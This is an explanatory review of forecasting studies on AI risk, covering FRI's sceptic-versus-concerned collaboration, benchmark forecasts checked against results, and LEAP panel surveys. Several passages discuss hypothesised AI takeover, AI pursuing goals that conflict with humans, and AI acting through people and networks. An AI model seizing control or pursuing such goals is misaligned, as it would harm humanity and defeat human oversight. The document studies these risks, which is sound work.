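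Both groups thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

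The sceptics expected a long delay because they thought some important tasks would still need people long after AI could do the others, as with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development and could act through people and computer networks without robots.

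The participants also disagreed about the goals an AI might have. Sceptics thought that only a small share of the very many possible goals would require human extinction, and that an AI trained on human material would probably absorb human values. Concerned participants, like the worried teams in 2022, thought that most ambitious goals would bring an AI into conflict with humans.

Participants could disagree both about how likely an event was and about what it would imply for AI risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe by 2100 more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took rapid growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others took it as a sign that people had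 learned to control AI.

### Agreement over a thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period: humanity going extinct through AI, the population falling by more than half, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
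| None of these harms by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The bottom row implies that the concerned group put the chance of serious harm at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. (The medians for separate periods need not add up to the total.) By this measure, the sceptics did not think AI was safe, but they expected its worst effects to come later and to stop short of extinction. Several described even their own low estimates as worryingly high.

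This agreement is weaker than it looks. The two groups may have had different disasters in mind. The sceptics' median forecast was 4% for a large fall in well-being by 2100 through human misuse of AI and 0.02% for AI intentionally causing extinction, while the concerned group's medians were 2% and 12%. Nobody has a record of forecasting over centuries, and people may give similar numbers simply because they know very little about the period. The timing also matters for policy, because a danger expected in 2040 requires different preparations from one expected in 2500.

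### Assumptions about how the world changes

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement comes from assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

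One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, described the two groups as making different calculations. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. In an invented example where extinction requires five failures, each with a 30% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival instead requires five successes, each with a 95% chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and the risk is about 23%. These results are close to the two groups' medians, although no single probability in either list looks extreme.

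Concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted demonstrations. Commenters on the online summary disputed whether this was a general difference in outlook. One said the concerned group's preference for theory might be special pleading unless the group reasoned the same way about other subjects. Another thought the preference followed from the group's position, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain why. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the concerned group's argument is wrong too.

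The project covered only AI risk, so it can't show whether the disagreement comes from broader differences in worldview. FRI has proposed testing whether the same people trust theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether people who do so make better or worse forecasts. Without such a test, "different worldviews" is mainly a name for the disagreement that the other explanations don't account for.

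Single probabilities may also hide how little people know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 but could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET recommends methods that report both the lower and upper figures. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a concerned person who counts every plausible one could give very different probabilities while knowing the same facts.

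### The sample, the definition and the hours

Twenty-two people are too few to represent superforecasters or AI experts, and FRI chose them because they disagreed. The gap between 0.12% and 20% is therefore partly due to how they were recruited, and is weak evidence of how far apart the wider groups are. Rosenberg and colleagues kept the project small so that people could engage closely, and they acknowledge that opinions within each group varied too much for broad conclusions. Open Philanthropy funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants and was to supply the judges for some questions, so its view of AI risk may have influenced the design.

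The definition of existential catastrophe leaves out a future in which AI takes control permanently but keeps many people alive. This affected at least one forecast. A concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to such takeovers, which they put at 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that better definitions might make the forecasts more useful. The question about 60% of humanity dying only partly covers these takeovers, because a takeover need not kill anyone. The question about AI replacing humans as the main force in the world covers them better, but some participants did not regard that outcome as bad.

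Sceptics worked more than twice as many hours as concerned participants and received reading and briefings on the case for concern. The project was therefore a fairly demanding test of whether more exposure to that case would persuade sceptics, but a weaker test of whether concerned people would change their minds after equally close study of the case against. FRI says the sceptics worked longer because they had additional tasks and chose to spend more time on their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that future projects try fewer participants, more time, in-person meetings and research assistance.

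### Conditional trees

The debate produced separate cruxes, but events before 2030 will happen in combination. A related FRI project uses AI experts' forecasts to build conditional trees, which arrange near-term questions in branches and are meant to be as informative as possible about AI risk. Participants in the adversarial collaboration also considered cruxes proposed by experts in this project.

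A tree starts with one question and branches according to the answer. Suppose an expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10%. She thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030, and puts the risk at 19% if it does and 4% if it does not. These figures are consistent with her overall estimate because 0.4 × 19% + 0.6 × 4% = 10%.

On the "yes" branch, the next question might be whether governments impose strict controls. If she gives that a 50% chance, with a risk of 8% if they do and 30% if they don't, the average is again 19%. The path from "yes" to no strict controls has a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5), and she would put the risk on it at 30%. On the "no" branch, a different second question might be more useful, since controls on an ability that AI lacks would matter less.

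Trees can therefore show how cruxes interact, which the adversarial collaboration could not, but they require a larger number of difficult judgements. A full tree with three levels needs seven questions and eight final estimates, and one with five levels needs 31 questions and 32 estimates. Only one path will happen, so nobody can check what the expert would have thought on the others.

*CruxBench* has AI systems write cruxes for many questions on the prediction market Polymarket, then measures how far the market price moves when each crux resolves. One price movement can't show what a crux was worth, because we can't observe how the price would have moved if the crux had resolved the other way. Under the method's assumptions, however, the average movement over many cruxes is an unbiased estimate of their average value of information.

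The test covered eight AI models and 293 market questions. More capable models generally wrote more informative cruxes, with a correlation of 0.90. But even the best models tested, including GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since surpassed, did only slightly better than a baseline that used random times. The method also needs a market price that responds to news, and questions that resolve soon enough to supply hundreds of examples. Neither is available for an existential catastrophe by 2100, so cruxes for that question still depend on what people say would change their minds.

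## AI forecasts checked against events

Superforecasters, AI experts and others have also forecast nearer-term events in AI, and many of those forecasts have now resolved. The results show who predicted the last few years of progress, and give some indication of whether people who forecast AI well view its dangers differently from the others.

### Steinhardt's contest, 2021–2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on four benchmarks, or standard tests. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score any system would reach by the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. The table shows the first year's results.

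| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. Only the last benchmark, a measure of robustness, improved more slowly than they expected.

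Timing exaggerated the error on MATH. A new model, Minerva, raised the best score from about 7% to 50%, and its results came out on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters were also poorly paid, at about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt had separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety around $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and the group had given only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% even by then.

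Using the next year's results, Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranked the Metaculus crowd and his own forecasts about equal first, followed by the AI experts from FRI's 2022 tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind's professionals. The MMLU result was again far outside Hypermind's forecast range. A participant in both contests suspected that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI, and that seeing the current score on screen had pulled their forecasts down.

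The ranking of the tournament's two groups was provisional because they had forecast scores for 2024 and 2030, not 2023. Steinhardt compared their forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus, which gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' forecasts and a 30% chance that it would exceed the 95th percentile of the AI experts' forecasts.

A year earlier, Steinhardt had guessed, largely from conversations with colleagues, that machine learning researchers would do even worse than the professional forecasters. He now thought that experts did better when they wrote down formal forecasts with some reward for accuracy, though the experts who volunteer to do this may also be the ones most likely to be right.

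### The first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them that September, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
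| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The experts gave the four outcomes probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But rapid improvement in language models led to all four, so together they provide little more evidence than one question would. A typical one of the four favours the experts by about 3 to 1.

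Climate technology, by contrast, advanced more slowly than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps people who specialise in a technology tend to expect more of it, though these are only a few examples.

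Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Participants did have some skill, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual superforecasters and experts nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This resembles the result of *Expert Political Judgment* and has a similar explanation. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. But the no-change rule would have done badly on the questions about AI benchmarks.

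Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

FRI had hoped the resolved questions would help show whose estimates of existential risk to trust, but they did not. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the best short-run forecasters had mostly given low estimates of the risk from AI, or mostly high ones, that would have been a reason to lean toward their estimates.

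Noise could still hide a real link. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Suppose more skilled forecasters do give lower estimates of risk, with a correlation of −0.3, and scores on the 38 questions have a correlation of 0.5 with skill. The observed correlation would then average only −0.15, which would be easy to miss in a study of this size.

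Thirty-eight questions can provide some evidence of individual skill, since 25 were enough to separate strong forecasters from weak ones in the 2011–2015 tournament. But the 2022 questions covered several subjects, and someone who expected little change would have done well on climate technology and badly on AI. Averaging scores across subjects could therefore hide a link between forecasters' risk estimates and their accuracy on AI. The AI questions alone are too few and too closely related to test for that link well.

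Another possibility is that the short-run questions don't bear on what people disagree about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides some support for this from a larger group of forecasters. It covers a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, who did slightly better but not significantly so.

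Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because high scores may not translate into useful work. Two people could therefore make identical forecasts for next year and disagree completely about 2050. The survey compared people by their expectations about timing, but the same reasoning applies to their estimates of risk.

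### A crowd that was mostly right about benchmarks

Respondents to that survey were unusually likely to expect rapid change. Half thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Around the start of 2025, they made their forecasts for the end of that year.

| Measure | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
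|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

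The crowd's forecasts were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench, and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. It was therefore possible to forecast rapid progress a year ahead. However, the forecasters were self-selected for their interest in AI, and one year of results can't show whether they had good judgement or an optimism that happened to match progress in 2025.

Their largest error was underestimating revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, and the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that, at the upper end of what many respondents assumed, gives only $19.2 billion. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

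### The panel's forecasts of mathematics and software

FRI now runs a panel, LEAP, that regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In August and September 2025 it asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

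In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On the 0–1 Brier scale, the panel's forecast of 60% by 2040 scores a respectable 0.16, but its forecast of 10% by 2027 scores a poor 0.81. The second score is more informative because the solution came only a year after the survey.

The panellists' explanations show how sensible methods misled them. Many panellists with low forecasts noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving another by the end of 2027 was about 9%, close to the panel's 10%. But the rate described human mathematicians, and it stopped being a good guide once AI could do such work. Panellists with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close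 to solving a Millennium problem, later revealed to be Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem but wrong about which company would solve it.

Some panellists who said 10% based their forecast on the prize rules rather than AI's ability. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many panellists thought this almost ruled out 2027 whatever AI could do. Some also read "substantially assist" strictly, while others counted any meaningful help.

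In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts thought a score of 90% or more was most likely. Across the panel's questions as a whole, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did. The best FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

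The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so a large jump in the score can reflect a modest improvement.

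METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, counted in hours of a human expert's time. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel started answering a question about it on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Superforecasters were no more cautious than experts in this case, and their forecast implies the record would double about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

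Checking such forecasts early makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. The forecasts that attract attention now will therefore mostly be ones that AI has already exceeded. The survey of 421 people avoids this problem because all its questions had the same deadline. Its errors on benchmarks were smaller, with some forecasts too high and others too low.

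Benchmarks are also limited evidence of general ability. Sarma and colleagues warn that test questions can leak into training data and that developers may optimise for particular tests. Leakage can't explain the solution to a Millennium problem, because the problem had no known answer.

### Todd's scoring by group

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of FRI's panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts. By his account, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

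Superforecasters most clearly underestimated AI revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, projected only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts Todd examined.

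AI researchers forecast AI's progress in mathematics poorly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. FRI's panel was far closer. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, and had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a level it passed a year earlier.

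Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a fixed number of percentage points each year, when they were growing in proportion to their size. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 10% after three more years, while doubling every year gives 32%.

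The ranking of the groups is less certain than the general finding that forecasts were too low. The groups did not all answer the same questions, and Todd selected the forecasts after many of the results were known. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers on the Millennium problems and on METR's measure, so the evidence that superforecasters did worse than experts still comes mainly from the 2022 tournament.

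He is also generous to company leaders. He writes that what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18, which means that some of their predictions took three times as long as promised. Leaders also seldom state the probabilities or criteria needed to score their predictions properly. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment, contrary to the boldest predictions.

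### Whether underestimating AI means underestimating danger

A forecaster who was surprised by how fast AI progressed should probably expect advanced AI sooner. How much this should raise her estimate of the danger depends on what she thinks will happen once it arrives.

In the survey after the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and a 1% chance if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. To be consistent, someone who gave those answers and has since become certain that it will arrive by 2070 should raise her estimate to 1%. That is more than four times her original estimate, but well below the 6% that experts gave on the same assumption.

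One could instead treat the tournament results as a reason to trust the experts more in general. Giving equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% produces an average of 1.7%. If the results on the AI questions shift the weights to 3 to 1 in the experts' favour, the average rises to 2.3%. Even this modest increase depends on the assumption that people who were right about benchmarks are more likely to be right about extinction, which the near-zero correlations in FRI's data do not support.

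There are better reasons for a surprised forecaster to worry more. Fast progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, robustness improved more slowly than forecasters expected, while other abilities improved faster. Dangerous abilities have also arrived sooner than many people expected. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and it did.

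But much of the sceptics' case was about how hard it would be to kill everyone and how people and governments would respond, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either. In FRI's 2023 debate, the sceptics thought AI was more likely to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or a comparable one by 2030 than the concerned participants did, and neither group expected such a result to change its view of the risk much.

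Many more of the 2022 tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the dangers of superintelligent machines, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. FRI plans to use the 2030 results to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views of existential risk. The first 38 questions were too short-range to show this.

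## Repeated surveys of experts and superforecasters since 2025

In June 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has many more experts than the 2022 tournament. FRI sends the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public five or six questions about AI roughly once a month, and plans to continue for at least three years.

### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They were 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. FRI wanted experts a government would be likely to consult, so it drew up lists of highly cited researchers, contributors to leading AI models, economists who study technology and staff at policy organisations.

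Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000, with extra prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

FRI listed 4,013 people it wanted to survey, and 280 of them (about 7%) completed a survey. The other experts joined through other routes, such as recommendations. In the first survey, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people FRI had set out to represent. Employees of the leading AI companies were under-represented, making up 8% of the experts but 18% of the target group.

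FRI corrects for such differences by weighting. For example, to reduce a group from 28% to 14% of the sample, it would count each member as half a person and everyone else as about 1.2. Its actual weights also account for age, experience, gender, education and continent. The weighting hardly changed the results, which is somewhat reassuring given the complaints about how FRI recruited its experts in 2022. But weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. An economist who thinks AI is mostly hype may be less willing to answer questions about it every month than an equally qualified economist who doesn't.

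### What asking again can show

Averages can differ between two separate surveys because people changed their minds or because different people answered. Surveying the same panel repeatedly lets researchers distinguish these explanations by comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones. It also produces a record of short-range forecasts about AI, which FRI hopes to use to see whether the most accurate panellists hold different views of the distant future.

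One weakness of panels is that people drop out. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, but only 4% between the second and third. Another is that panellists can read the published results and adjust their next answers to match, so a group may converge without anyone having learned anything new about AI.

For most quantities, FRI asks each person for three numbers, which the outcome should have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Researchers can then separate each forecaster's own uncertainty from the disagreement between forecasters. The total variance of the panel's beliefs equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their central estimates. Suppose one expert expects 10%, another expects 30%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average individual variance and the variance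 between the experts are both 100, so each makes up half of the total of 200.

Across the questions in the first three surveys, panellists' individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement among them for 51%. One question asked what share of American working hours would involve help from generative AI in 2030. The median expert said 18%, but a quarter said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. The background material gave the current share as 2%, but a later version of the source study implied about 4%. Some panellists might have given higher answers had they seen the newer estimate.

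Little of this disagreement is between professions. *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the project, reports that 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not consistently more sceptical than computer scientists, and people at AI companies were not consistently more excited than people outside them. But most groups had about 70 people, so the comparisons could miss modest differences.

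Experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers to most questions. In the November and December 2025 survey, for instance, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that people with similar forecasts often had very different reasons for them. Some thought high company valuations and rapid construction were signs of a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring.

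### Changes of view between mid-2025 and spring 2026

FRI repeated a question for the first time in April and May 2026. Panellists estimated how much AI would have affected society by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists divided 100% probability among the levels, and FRI calculated each person's expected level. Someone who gives levels 8 and 9 a 50% chance each has an expected level of 8.5.

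The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times.

| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. The level that superforecasters most often considered most likely rose from 7 in 2025, chosen by 38% of them, to 8 in 2026, chosen by 43%.

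The averages rose only slightly compared with how much individual answers changed. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. Some of the larger changes probably occurred because people interpreted a vague scale differently nine months later. But random changes should mostly cancel out in an average, and the averages rose in both groups.

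FRI's data can't show why superforecasters moved further. They may have done so because they started lower and had more to catch up on after another year of fast progress, or because they could see in the published results that experts expected more than they did. No one will be able to check whether the revision made them more accurate, because FRI considers the forecasting question too subjective to resolve.

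### Dates for human-level AI

The headline of FRI's post on the same survey says that experts and superforecasters "update their AI timelines", but the survey repeated only the question about impact. The questions about dates were new, so the answers show how the groups differ, not how their views have changed.

FRI asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

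These dates are easy to misread because they assume that the event happens. An expert who gave the median answers would see an 80% chance that the milestone is ever reached and, if it is, a 50% chance that this happens by 2050 and a 75% chance that it happens by 2065. Her overall chance would be 40% for 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% for 2065 (0.8 × 75%). It would pass 50% between those years, perhaps around 2057.

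The groups differed more over software. The median forecast for when AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The experts' date is later than their own forecast for the end of 2026 implied. Under that forecast, the length of task AI could complete would double about every seven months and pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters' two answers were more consistent, but both groups seem to have expected the trend to slow soon after the period they forecast in detail.

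### The dispute over the progress scenarios

Many of LEAP's later questions use three scenarios for AI in 2030 that FRI wrote for the first survey. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all freelance software jobs that take such a person up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people in most fields, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in months or less.

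The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. FRI first reported these figures as the chances experts gave each scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* compared the error to confusing a candidate's share of the vote with her chance of winning. A forecast that she will get 55% of the vote may imply that she is almost certain to win.

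The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far an expert's probability of rapid progress could be from her best answer to the survey question. In an example adapted from that post, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. FRI scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects, 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%.

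The gap can be just as large in the other direction. An expert with the same opinion of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4.5% chance.

Most panellists probably did no such calculation. The scenarios ran to several pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question. If many panellists simply gave their own probability of rapid progress, FRI's original wording was about right by accident. Nobody can tell how many did, so the 23% can't be treated as either a probability or a predicted share of votes.

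FRI corrected its paper and its announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, so it could not score a direct question but can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger also argued that predictions of what the whole panel will say are useful even from someone with stubborn opinions. As titotal replied, a single answer mixes a person's view of AI with their view of the panel. The post suggests asking for both and scoring only the view of the panel. This seems the better design, and it resembles what FRI did in 2022.

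Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the mistake, also objected that the slow scenario is already ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had to choose it as the nearest match, and such an ambitious lowest option may have raised people's expectations. Other readers thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, which suggests that panellists also interpreted it quite differently from one another.

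Responding to the criticism, Karger said the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted this. The criticism most affects the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. But that finding also rests on other forecasts, such as 2% growth in white-collar jobs by 2030, when some of those executives were predicting mass unemployment.

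In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected that FRI's February 2026 post summarizing a later survey made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability. It said the full report was more nuanced.

### The risk survey of mid-2026

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about the dangers of AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters were most often thinking of cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

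Both groups thought that such an event, if it ever happened, had a 50% chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying each group's two medians gives an overall chance by 2035 of 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

Superforecasters are therefore not generally reluctant to predict harm from AI. Their low estimates in 2022 were for events that would kill at least a tenth of humanity, more than ten million times as many people as the 50 in this question. In the previous survey, though, 70% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

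The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked about a catastrophe on that larger scale, caused directly by AI, under the slow and rapid scenarios. The right-hand column, taken from FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the experts' forecasts without assuming either scenario.

| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
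| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | |

FRI describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. Panellists at both ends of the range agreed that fast progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

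The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. In that scenario, the median expert attributed two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% if progress is slow.

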